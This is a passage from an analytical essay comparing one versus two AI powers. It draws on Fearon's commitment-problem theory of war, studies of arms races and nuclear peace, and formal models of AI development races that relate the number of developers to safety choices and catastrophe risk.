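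If the declining country attacks now, it can expect 70 per cent of $200 billion, minus $20 billion, which is $120 billion. If it waits, it can expect only 30 per cent of $100 billion, minus $20 billion, from a war in the second decade, which is $10 billion. The rising country would then need to leave it only $10 billion to avoid a war.

| What the declining country gets | First decade | Second decade | Total |
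|---|---|---|---|
| War now | – | – | $120 billion |
| The best offer it can believe | $100 billion | $10 billion | $110 billion |
| A better deal that it can't believe | $65 billion | $65 billion | $130 billion |

The deal in the last row would be better for both countries than war. The rising country would get $70 billion, compared with $40 billion from a war now. But in the second decade it could cut the declining country's share from 65 to 10, and no court could stop it. Even if the rising country gave up all its income in the first decade, that wouldn't make up for the loss, so the declining country attacks.

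The attacker in this example isn't mistaken about anything and doesn't expect its rival to invade. Fearon stresses that it fears the peace it would have to accept later. His full model has an endless series of periods, in each of which the region is worth 1. The declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ is the rising state's chance of winning now, p₂ is its chance from the next period onwards, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is how much each period counts relative to the one before. Patience makes war more likely here. As δ approaches 1 the right side shrinks towards zero, because a patient state cares more about all the bad years ahead.

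A smaller decline or a costlier war can keep the peace. If the declining country still had a 50 per cent chance of winning in ten years, its rival would have to leave it $30 billion in the second decade, so waiting could be worth up to $130 billion in total. If war cost each side $50 billion, attacking now would be worth only $90 billion, and the declining country would do better to take $100 billion in the first decade and then lose the region. Nuclear weapons raise the cost of war enormously. That is probably the best reason to expect a declining nuclear power to accept its decline.

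Fearon's historical example is Germany in 1914. German leaders expected the Russian army to keep growing, and a stronger Russia would have pushed harder in the Balkans at Austria's expense. Russia could not credibly promise to hold back once it was stronger. This made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon doesn't think it caused the war by itself, since Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

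He also describes a commitment problem that arises when striking first gives an advantage. Suppose whichever side attacks first has an 80 per cent chance of winning. Each side then wants at least 80 per cent of the value of whatever they are disputing, minus its own cost of fighting. A peaceful division can satisfy both only if their combined costs are at least 60 per cent of that value. This quantifies crisis stability. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, and he cites Robert Powell's argument that Schelling's spiral of mutual fear can't occur between rational opponents.

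### When one of two powers pulls ahead

Powell (2006) later showed that several of Fearon's commitment problems share the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. An intelligence explosion could be the largest and fastest such shift ever. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to a state close to superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of a rival attacking first. A superpower that nobody could punish would find it very hard to make a believable promise about how it would behave.

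The risk may be smaller than the model implies. The falling state may not see the shift coming, or may not believe it, and it would attack only if it thought an attack would work. Fearon argues in his chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues that even an AI leader couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. If he is right, the falling state would have much less to lose by waiting. On the other hand, it could choose something far less drastic than war, such as sabotage.

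The rising state can also make itself less frightening by giving away some of its new strength, and in Fearon's model it may gain by doing so. European powers sometimes did this when they let a rival take territory to balance their own conquests. For AI this might mean sharing computing power or giving the rival access to the leading models. But the rival could use that help to overtake the rising state, which could also keep its best system to itself.

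The only modern shift from two powers to one was peaceful. The Soviet Union weakened throughout the 1980s and never attacked to stop its decline. Its thousands of warheads protected it from invasion, and it fell apart from within, which few people on either side expected. The United States didn't attack in the late 1940s either, when it expected to lose its nuclear monopoly. These cases are encouraging, but neither country thought its rival was about to become strong enough to disarm it.

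### Arms races and war

Two close rivals are likely to race, so it matters whether arms races lead to war. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. The disputes that followed an arms race nearly always escalated to war, and the others hardly ever did. In 1983 Paul Diehl counted the cases again using different rules and found a much weaker link between arms races and war.

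| | Disputes after an arms race that led to war | Other disputes that led to war |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |

One difference between Wallace's and Diehl's studies is how they counted the world wars. Wallace split each large war into pairs of countries, so that Germany against France and Germany against Russia were separate cases. Erich Weede and other critics objected that this turned a few wars into many. If an arms race helped cause the First World War, that is one piece of evidence, however many pairs of countries fought. Diehl combined such cases.

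They also measured arms races differently. Wallace multiplied the growth rates of the two countries' military spending, so a very fast build-up by one side could count as a race even if the other was barely building. Diehl required both sides to raise spending by at least 8 per cent a year for three years. His definition is closer to what most people mean by an arms race, but it left him with only 12 races.

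Susan Sample tried to reconcile these results in studies from 1997 on. She found that before the Second World War, mutual build-ups made disputes between major powers more likely to end in war, but not afterwards. Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation, though most of the later evidence comes from a single pair of rivals.

None of these studies can easily separate the effect of arms from the effect of the hostility that leads countries to buy them. Similarly, people who install burglar alarms probably suffer more burglaries than average, because they tend to live where burglaries are common.

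### Pairs with nuclear weapons

The statistical case for nuclear parity rests largely on *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009), which estimates how nuclear weapons change the chance that a pair of states will fight. The odds of war dropped steeply when both states had them, but war and smaller clashes both became more likely when only one did. The paper also found that two nuclear states take more risks in smaller disputes, perhaps because each is confident that the other won't let a dispute escalate too far. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox.

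These results seem to favour two equal powers over one, but they did not hold up when Bell and Miller (2013) reran the analysis. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* reports that a computational error had made nuclear pairs look 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars than other pairs. With more suitable methods, they were not significantly less likely to do so.

A number like 2.7 million usually means that one group in the data has no wars. The standard method's estimate of that group's risk then keeps falling towards zero, and the resulting figure is meaningless. By the end of 2000, the five recognised nuclear powers had accumulated about 420 pair-years, counting one for each year that two of them both had the bomb. If similar states without the bomb went to war once in every 1,000 pair-years, there would be a 66 per cent chance of seeing no wars in 420, even if the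 bomb made no difference. Three of the ten pairs, those among the United States, Britain and France, were also allies and unlikely to fight anyway.

The other disagreement is about each pair's history. Bell and Miller accounted for how much the two states had fought before either got the bomb. India and Pakistan, for example, had already fought several wars, so their later clashes don't show that nuclear weapons made them reckless. After this adjustment, the increase in small clashes between two nuclear states disappeared. Pairs with only one nuclear state still had more small clashes, but not more wars. Bell and Miller think this is because a new nuclear power takes an interest in more places and starts quarrels with countries it has never fought.

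Even this finding depends partly on the statistical method. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden* criticises Bell and Miller for pooling very different pairs of states in a single regression. Bolivia and Mongolia have almost nothing to fight about, with or without nuclear weapons, so they are an odd baseline for the superpowers. When the paper handled these differences in other ways, the emboldening effect was less robust, and nuclear states were less likely to be targets in military disputes.

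In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) suggest that the results are mixed because researchers have left out indirect conflicts, in which a state fights its rival through others. When they included these conflicts, they found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to fight indirectly. This fits the Cold War, when the Soviet Union armed the United States' enemies in Vietnam and the United States armed the Soviet Union's enemies in Afghanistan.

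An arsenal's capabilities may matter more than whether a country has one. In the model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024), conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, because leaders are more afraid to start a small war that could easily become a nuclear one. Crisis stability may therefore make conventional war more likely, since two powers with secure arsenals can fight over smaller things with less fear of nuclear war.

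### Does the bigger arsenal win?

A lead in AI might fall well short of a decisive strategic advantage and still let a country get its way in a crisis. The closest thing to evidence is a dispute over whether the state with more nuclear weapons tends to win. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argues that it does. He treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks, and argues that the side with the larger arsenal can hold out longer because it would suffer less in a war. His data contain 52 observations from 20 crises between 1945 and 2001, four of which were in South Asia, according to South Asian Voices. A chapter based on the same kind of data, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, estimates that superior states are over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals.

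Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a very different conclusion in the same journal issue, and the three scholars argued about it on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Sechser and Fuhrmann studied more than 200 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded that another change its behaviour or face force. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states. They reasoned that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing territory, and that using one would have such serious consequences for the attacker that few targets believe the threat.

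Both studies could be right, because they test different things. Kroenig compares nuclear states with each other to see whether the one with the bigger arsenal does better, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann mostly test whether having any nuclear weapons helps. Kroenig also counts a state as winning if it resists a demand, while Sechser and Fuhrmann look only at whether demands work. Nuclear superiority might therefore help a country keep what it has without helping it take anything.

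Deciding who won is also hard. Khrushchev took his missiles out of Cuba but got two American promises in return, and a dataset has to reduce that outcome to a word or two.

Kroenig's sample is also small. Higgins, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, describes it as 26 disputes between pairs of states, so the 52 observations count each dispute twice, once from each side. When one side wins, the other usually loses, so the second observation adds little information. Kroenig uses these few cases to separate the effect of superiority from the effects of conventional strength, second-strike capability and the importance of the issue, so recoding two or three crises could change the result. As the title suggests, Higgins puts more weight on whether an arsenal can survive an attack than on its size.

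Charles Glaser, a scholar of nuclear strategy, raises a more basic objection in a roundtable published by H-Diplo/ISSF. Kroenig's argument depends partly on the superior state being able to kill more people than its enemy can. Glaser doubts that this gives the superior state any real leverage when both countries would be ruined. A president who expects to lose forty cities is unlikely to take more risks just because the other side would lose sixty.

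The dispute still matters for policy. When an official panel recommended a large American build-up against Russia and China, Carnegie Endowment (2023) responded that superiority has often failed to bring its promised advantages. Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) goes further and calls the theory of strategic superiority incoherent, its historical evidence selective and the resulting policies dangerous. Both concern arsenals that leave the weaker side able to retaliate, so they are of little help in judging an AI lead that could take that ability away.

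### Few rivals, and the quarrels nobody sees

These statistics come from very few rivalries. There has been one long contest between two nuclear superpowers and one period with a single great power. Waltz's two explanations for peace, having two powers and having nuclear weapons, were both present for almost the whole Cold War, so researchers can't determine statistically how much each contributed. Including Britain, France, India or Israel gives them more data, but no more superpower rivalries to study.

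States also choose which quarrels to pursue, and datasets contain only the quarrels that became serious. Suppose a strong state makes 100 demands. The weaker side quietly gives in to 80 that it cares little about. The other 20 turn into crises, and the strong state wins half of them. Anyone who studied only the crises would put the strong state's success rate at 50 per cent, when it is really 90 per cent.

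*The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* finds that among states with arsenals of similar size, having the larger one is associated with winning crises. When the gap is huge, the larger arsenal brings no advantage. The article's explanation is that a vastly weaker state gives in early unless its survival is at stake, and then it won't back down. But *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* finds that a superior arsenal doesn't make a crisis with a nuclear-armed opponent less likely. If weaker states generally gave in early, we might expect fewer crises.

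This problem would be especially severe with a single AI superpower. If its lead were so large that other countries gave in without being threatened, there would be hardly any crises on record, and a historian could easily mistake that for harmony.

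## How the number of racers changes safety spending in formal models

There have been few superpower rivalries to study, so economists and AI researchers have built models of races. They specify what each racer wants and can do, work out what it would rationally choose, and then vary the number of racers. Most of these models concern companies or unspecified "teams", not states.

### A race that rewards carelessness

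Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The race has four rules:

1. Each team has an ability, c, which it can't change.
2. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk).
3. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins everybody.

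A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with enmity 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's ability, and that the best team leads the second-best by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning in this way would be worth about s − Δ to the second team. Letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s is greater than Δ/e, and the leader can afford a safety level of

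s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. The second team could win by cutting its safety to 0.3, but that would be worth 0.3, the same as it gets if the leader wins (half of 0.6).

A sole developer has nobody to outrun. Its payoff is simply s, so it chooses 1 and there is no disaster.

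The size of the lead depends on how many teams there are. If each team's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the best of n teams leads the next by 1/(n + 1) on average, which is a third for two teams and a sixth for five. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is

1 − [1 − (1 − e)ⁿ⁺¹] / [e(n + 1)].

At enmity 1, the formula gives 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. At enmity 0.5, it gives 42 and 67 per cent. The formula applies only when there are at least two teams. For a single team at enmity 1 it gives 50 per cent, because it measures that team's lead over an imaginary rival with no ability.

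In both cases, going from one developer to two adds more risk than going from two to five. If the model is roughly right, whether there is one developer or two matters more for safety than whether a few more join the race.

Rivals can also improve safety by lowering enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by the winner to give part of its profits to good causes. Suppose companies pledge half, and consider the money going to those causes 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls from 1 to 0.625, and a company with a lead of 0.3 raises its safety from 0.3 to 0.48. Two states could try something similar by promising to share the benefits of advanced AI. But a state that won a decisive strategic advantage could break its promise, which is the commitment problem that Fearon identified in wars.

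### What the racers know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when teams know only their own ability, or not even that. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for abilities between 0 and 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
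| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The safest of these conditions is the one in which teams know nobody's ability, not even their own. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell whether cutting corners would help, and it would bear the extra risk whenever it won. Once teams know their own ability, the weak ones take more risks. Learning their rivals' abilities too can then make the race safer if the teams are far apart, or more dangerous if they are nearly level.

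More teams can even reduce the danger if ability matters much more than corner-cutting. When abilities range from 0 to 5, a team gains comparatively little by giving up all safety. If each team knows only its own ability and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two.

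All of this assumes that the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, build it into a version with exactly two states. They add a number m for how decisive the race is. If k is a state's ability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

eᵐᵏ¹ / (eᵐᵏ¹ + eᵐᵏ²),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. When two equally able states start with the same safety level and one of them lowers it by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 52.5 per cent if m is 1, and to 73 per cent if m is 10. With m at 1 it would be foolish to give up much safety for so little. As m grows, the race becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

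Adding luck to the model changes the result about information. Knowing the rival's ability as well as one's own, rather than only one's own, makes the race more dangerous when it is very decisive but safer when it isn't. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch comes when m, the measure of decisiveness, is about 6. They expect races to be decisive in their last stages, when everyone can see what remains to be done. This complicates verification, because inspectors who count a rival's chips also reveal how close the race is. In the model, that knowledge makes the race safer early on but more dangerous near the end.

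They use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast roughly how long the work would take, and they spent heavily to finish sooner. The physicist Edward Teller had privately urged a delay because he feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, and the test went ahead in 1945. The example fits the model, but the United States had also entered World War II by 1942, which would explain the hurry just as well.

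Two of the article's extensions are relevant to the United States and China. In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. In the first extension, the loser may also run dangerous tests during the race, and both states become less careful because each benefits less from its own caution. The second assumes that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. A democracy is then less careful against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it has to respond when its rival cuts corners.

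A large lead doesn't always improve safety either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of a leader and a laggard, a weak or moderately hostile laggard avoids a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a model by Stafford and colleagues, a bigger gap raises the risk when the rivals are bitter enemies. This suggests that safety as well as peace could suffer while one power pulls ahead.

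### Why companies hurry

These models don't track how long the race takes, so being slow harms a racer only if it loses. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies how long three AI labs would take to go from systems that can automate the engineering side of AI research to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. Gan calls this time the takeoff period.

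Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers. Safety knowledge accumulates every month, so a slower lab knows more about controlling its systems by the time they become dangerous, but it is also exposed to its existing systems for longer. A catastrophe at one lab wipes out every lab's future profits.

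Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, H, which corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e⁻ᴴ. A hazard of 1.39 means a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, for instance. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if the delay would reduce the hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs, r is a lab's monthly discount rate (how much less it values success a month later), π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner, and κ is how much a head start improves a lab's chances. In the main version, being a year ahead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

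The discount rate appears as Nr because each lab ignores most of the damage it might do. With three labs, each bears only a third of the losses its speed might cause, so a delay has to do three times as much good before it seems worthwhile to the lab. The other term represents the contest for the prize, which makes each lab want to finish before its rivals even though someone will win the prize however fast the labs go.

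In the main version of the model, which has three labs, a lab will wait another month only if doing so cuts the hazard by about 0.083. Of that, 0.0025 comes from discounting, 0.005 from the damage the lab ignores and 0.075 from the contest. If a common rule set the same research share for every lab, the required cut would be only 0.0025.

If there is only one lab (N = 1), both extra terms vanish and only discounting is left. The lab has no rival to beat, and it bears all of the loss if something goes wrong, or at least all of the industry's loss.

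| Number of labs | Hazard cut needed to accept another month | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

In this model, the sole lab behaves exactly as three labs would under a common rule, so a monopoly and a working treaty are equally safe. The sole lab still accepts a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe because, unlike the sole developer in the earlier model, it loses something by waiting.

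The table is based on the assumption that total danger doesn't depend on the number of labs if they all work at the same pace. If each lab adds its own fixed amount of danger, a single lab would take 55 months and run a risk of about 4 per cent. Adding labs can then make each one slow down, but total risk still rises with each added lab up to five, the most that Gan tries.

### Which of the two forces matters more

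The contest's share of the added risk depends partly on whether you remove it before or after the other cause, which is each lab's failure to count all the damage that its own research might cause. If the contest is removed first, three labs would take 55 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 per cent, closing 91 per cent of the gap between the race and the common rule. If each lab already counted all that damage, the chance would be 33 per cent, and then removing the contest would close only 39 per cent of the original gap. Neither figure is the "true" share, because the two causes multiply each other's effects.

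Gan also tests a less dangerous version, in which the race has a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe and a common rule reduces it to 3.8 per cent. Racing is still much more dangerous than coordinating, but the gap is 21 percentage points, down from 69 in the main version. The contest explains 44 per cent of the gap, averaged over both orders, compared with 65 per cent in the main version.

Some remedies work much better than others in the model:

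- **A common rule with a deadline.** If the labs may delay by no more than 12 months, the best common rule still leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.
- **Publishing everything.** If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule.
- **Restraint by one lab.** If one lab cut its research to 0.06 per cent of its computing power, its rivals would slow only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent, about a quarter of what the common rule achieves.
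- **More safety research.** If every lab spent 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent, because the labs would respond by racing faster. With a common rule on speed as well, it would be 4 per cent.

Because of the last result, Gan doubts that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, will slow the race.

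The result about publishing is surprising, since openness usually seems like a way to spread dangerous technology. The result holds only if labs publish everything immediately. A lab that published six months late would have a six-month head start, and some of the contest would return. Gan's model also leaves out a difficulty for states, which is that openness would ease a contest between two powers only if both practised it. If American labs published everything while China kept its own findings secret, the United States would give up its lead.

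### Splitting an industry, or adding to it

A world can have two AI powers because the second has built its own chips and data centres, or because the two divide existing resources. In Gan's model, every new lab has its own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead model firms that share a fixed pool of resources. In their model, dividing the pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed and makes AGI more likely to end in disaster once somebody builds it.

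They also find a critical number of firms, beyond which every firm races even though it expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, this is because a catastrophe would hit a firm that stayed out of the race as hard as one that took part.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a firm values winning at 100 and a catastrophe at −150, and its rivals' race has a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. Staying out is worth 0.5 × −150, or −75. If the firm joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 52 per cent, but the firm has a one in four chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided. Joining is worth 0.52 × −150 plus 0.48 × 0.25 × 100, or −66. The firm therefore joins and increases the danger. Because it would still much prefer that nobody raced, its head could sincerely ask for regulation while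 buying more chips.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Below it, extra resources may reduce the chance of disaster because firms put some of them into safety, while above it they may increase that chance. Limiting computing power could therefore make a race between two well-funded rivals more dangerous, though it might make a race among many firms safer.

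UChicago Harris is more hopeful than Gan about one developer's restraint. If a company could convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone might be better off. A cautious government-run project could have the same effect. In the main version of Gan's model, rivals also slow down when one lab slows down a lot, but by much less. The benefit of one developer's restraint therefore depends largely on how strongly rivals respond, which neither model measures.

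An earlier paper by one of the three, *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn 2025), finds that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that further competitors make the race less reckless. This contradicts most of the other results on going from two racers to five, but it agrees with them that going from one to two increases the danger, which is the comparison that matters most for bipolar competition.

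### A sole developer with human faults

The sole developer in these models is idealized. It knows how dangerous its systems are, no election or dictator hurries it, and it needs no outsiders to point out its mistakes. Gan's formula makes it possible to test how much some of these assumptions matter.

Suppose a sole lab belongs to a government whose leader has a 45 per cent chance of losing office each year and doesn't care what happens to the project afterwards. This leader discounts the future by about 5 per cent a month, which gives the lab as strong a reason to hurry as having one rival would. The lab would finish in 28 months with a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. Few leaders are that selfish or insecure, but raising the discount rate from the 3 per cent a year that Gan assumes to 9 per cent is enough to double the chance of catastrophe from 6 to 12 per cent.

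Overconfidence works in much the same way. A sole lab would behave like one of two racing labs if it thought the hazard was a twentieth of its true size, which amounts to believing that a full-speed takeoff has a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe when the true figure is 75 per cent. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. Those surveys did not ask about a full-speed race, and the researchers may be right. Still, experts disagree enough that a sole developer could be this wrong without ignoring expert opinion.

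The Manhattan Project is a partial real-world test of these models. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. By then the Americans knew of no serious competitor, but they were still at war with Japan and so had other reasons to hurry.

Like a sole developer, two racers can be impatient and overconfident, but they also face competition. Having more developers also makes it more likely that at least one is reckless. If one developer in five is reckless, that chance is 20 per cent with a single developer, 36 per cent with two and 67 per cent with five. In Polborn's model, the most reckless competitor determines how much risk the others can end up taking. So human faults weaken the argument for a sole developer but don't reverse it, unless having no rival makes those faults worse.

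Safety might suffer under a single AI superpower, because a government with no competitor has nobody with both the expertise and the motive to expose its errors. None of these models includes such a critic, so we can't use them to estimate how much safety would suffer without one. The critic need not be a rival power, though. In 1960, for example, members of the US Congress found the poorly guarded bombs in Europe. A single AI superpower would need a legislature, press or regulator that its AI project couldn't silence.

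### What nobody has measured

Gan describes these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates, so the gap between 18 and 69 months is not a finding about the AI industry. The 18 months and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe are inputs, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, and sets κ to match. The size of the prize, the growth of computing power and the discount rate are assumptions too. The 69 months and the 6 per cent follow if all of these inputs and assumptions are right.

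Some changes to the inputs completely change the conclusion. If safety researchers learned nothing over time, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. If the takeoff period were shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ would make labs choose to put half their computing power into research. With κ at its usual value, they would put in 95 per cent.

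Enmity is equally hard to estimate. Nobody has measured how bad the US government would consider a Chinese victory compared with a disaster that ruined both countries, and the answer probably changes with the president. The simpler models also treat safety purely as a disadvantage, which it isn't always.

Finally, the racers in these models are developers, and one country can have several. A single AI superpower with five competing companies would belong in the bottom row of the table, with an 81 per cent chance of catastrophe. Two rival powers with one national project each would belong in the second row, at 53 per cent. The United States already has more than one leading company. In these models, its lead over China would make AI safer only if it used that lead to restrain its own companies. It could do that more easily than two rival governments could restrain each other.

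## When two racers hold back, and when they do not

In most of the models described so far, developers choose a safety level or a speed once and can't react to one another, although real rivals can. If the United States slowed down, China could slow down too or use the time to catch up, and the United States could then change its mind. Several recent models include such responses, or at least cover what each side would do if the other paused. Their results differ on whether fear of a shared disaster would hold two rivals back.

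### Pacing and racing

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two AI firms that see each other's progress and can change speed at any time. They think that their results might also apply to the United States and China. The model has four rules:

1. Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed.
2. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than racing. It stands for the progress of safety research and institutions, and neither firm can change it.
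3. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster may strike that ends both firms' profits for good. At or below the threshold there is no risk.
4. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises, and shrinks at a lower rate, β, as its rival's capability rises.

Two firms that are level at the threshold can either race or pace. A firm that paces moves at speed g and never takes a risk.

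Suppose a year of racing raises a firm's own profit by 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent, and the threshold rises at half of racing speed. If both firms race, each one's profit grows by 10 per cent a year. If both pace, it grows by 5 per cent. Racing together therefore earns each firm an extra 5 per cent a year, which isn't worth it if the yearly risk of disaster is higher than that. In general, permanent pacing pays both firms better than permanent racing when the yearly risk, λ, is high enough that

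λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

This assumes the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. If the risk grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant risk that would make racing equally unattractive.

But a firm can't simply choose between these two outcomes, because its rival might race whatever it does. If a firm with a narrow lead then slows to the threshold's speed, it loses half of its own 20 per cent growth, and its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. Slowing down alone pays only when

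λ > (1 − g)α,

which is 10 per cent a year in the example. The two cutoffs create three regions. The table gives one risk level from each, with values in years of today's profit and a discount rate of 30 per cent a year.

| Yearly risk above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.0 | 4.3 | Only racing |
| 8% | 4.0 | 3.6 | Either |
| 12% | 4.0 | 3.1 | Only pacing |

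The middle region is troubling because both firms would gain from pacing, yet both may race forever without either making a mistake. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a narrow lead slows down until its rival draws level, then races again. If the rival races throughout, the leader earns about 1.5 per cent less than by racing from the start.

The threat of a permanent race also helps sustain pacing. The firms can both keep pacing if each understands that speeding up would make both race forever. In the middle region that threat is believable, because racing is the best response to a rival that always races.

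Fiercer competition makes pacing more attractive here, whereas enmity increases the danger in the one-shot models. If a rival's year of racing cut a firm's profit by 18 per cent instead of 10, racing together would add only 1 per cent a year, and pacing would be better at any risk above 1 per cent. Two states that cared only about relative power would gain nothing by racing together. But the upper cutoff would still be 10 per cent, so they could end up in a race neither wanted.

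### Why a firm without a rival might race

Fudenberg and Koh's model is about two firms, but we can use its formulas to calculate what a lone firm would do. In the example, the lone firm's profit would grow by 20 per cent a year if it raced and by 10 per cent if it paced, so it would pace only if the risk were above 10 per cent a year. The general formula for this cutoff is (1 − g)α, the same as the upper cutoff for two firms. At a risk of 8 per cent, two rivals might pace, but the lone firm would race, because racing is worth 5.6 years of today's profit to it and pacing only 5.0. Its chance of disaster within ten years would then be 55 per cent.

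Two rivals give up less by slowing down together than a lone firm gives up by slowing down, because each rival cancels out part of the other's gains. The lone firm would have kept everything it gained from extra capability, so it gives up the full amount.

The earlier models gave the opposite result, with a sole developer being the safest. In Gan's model, a sole lab will eventually win the prize anyway, so it loses little by delaying. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race has no end, and slower growth costs money every year. The result also depends on how much a lone firm gains from better AI. If a year of racing raised its profit by only 8 per cent, perhaps because it already dominated every market, it would pace at any risk above 4 per cent, and so be more cautious than the two rivals. The firms in this model care only about losing their own profits, whereas a government that counted its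 citizens' lives would pace at lower risks, with or without a rival.

Two rivals can be more cautious than a lone firm only if they can restart development after stopping. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a firm that stops developing AI can never restart. Under that assumption, the more advanced of two rivals always goes at least as far as a monopolist would. A firm that has stopped can't threaten to start again, so its rival can continue without fear of a response. A pause that each side could quickly end may therefore be easier to keep than a permanent ban.

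### Distance, secrecy and trust

Pacing works only if AI isn't too far ahead of safety. In the September model, systems already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause, so waiting for safety to catch up means living with the risk while giving up growth. With the example's numbers and a risk of 8 per cent a year, two evenly matched firms would wait up to about a year. If safety needed longer, both would race forever. At a risk of 12 per cent a year, they would wait up to about 22 months.

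The pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh describe also requires the leader to give up its lead. The firm behind races until it catches up, and both pace only after that. Catching up doesn't add to the danger, because the risk depends only on the more capable firm's position. But if China were the one catching up, the strategy would be hard to explain to American voters.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. In an extension of the model, each firm sees its rival's systems only when they are released, some time after development. A firm that secretly speeds up can therefore build a lasting lead before its rival responds. With the example's numbers and a risk of 6 per cent, pacing can last only if firms release their systems within about ten months of developing them. At 8 per cent the limit is about three and a half years, and above 10 per cent pacing can last however long the delay.

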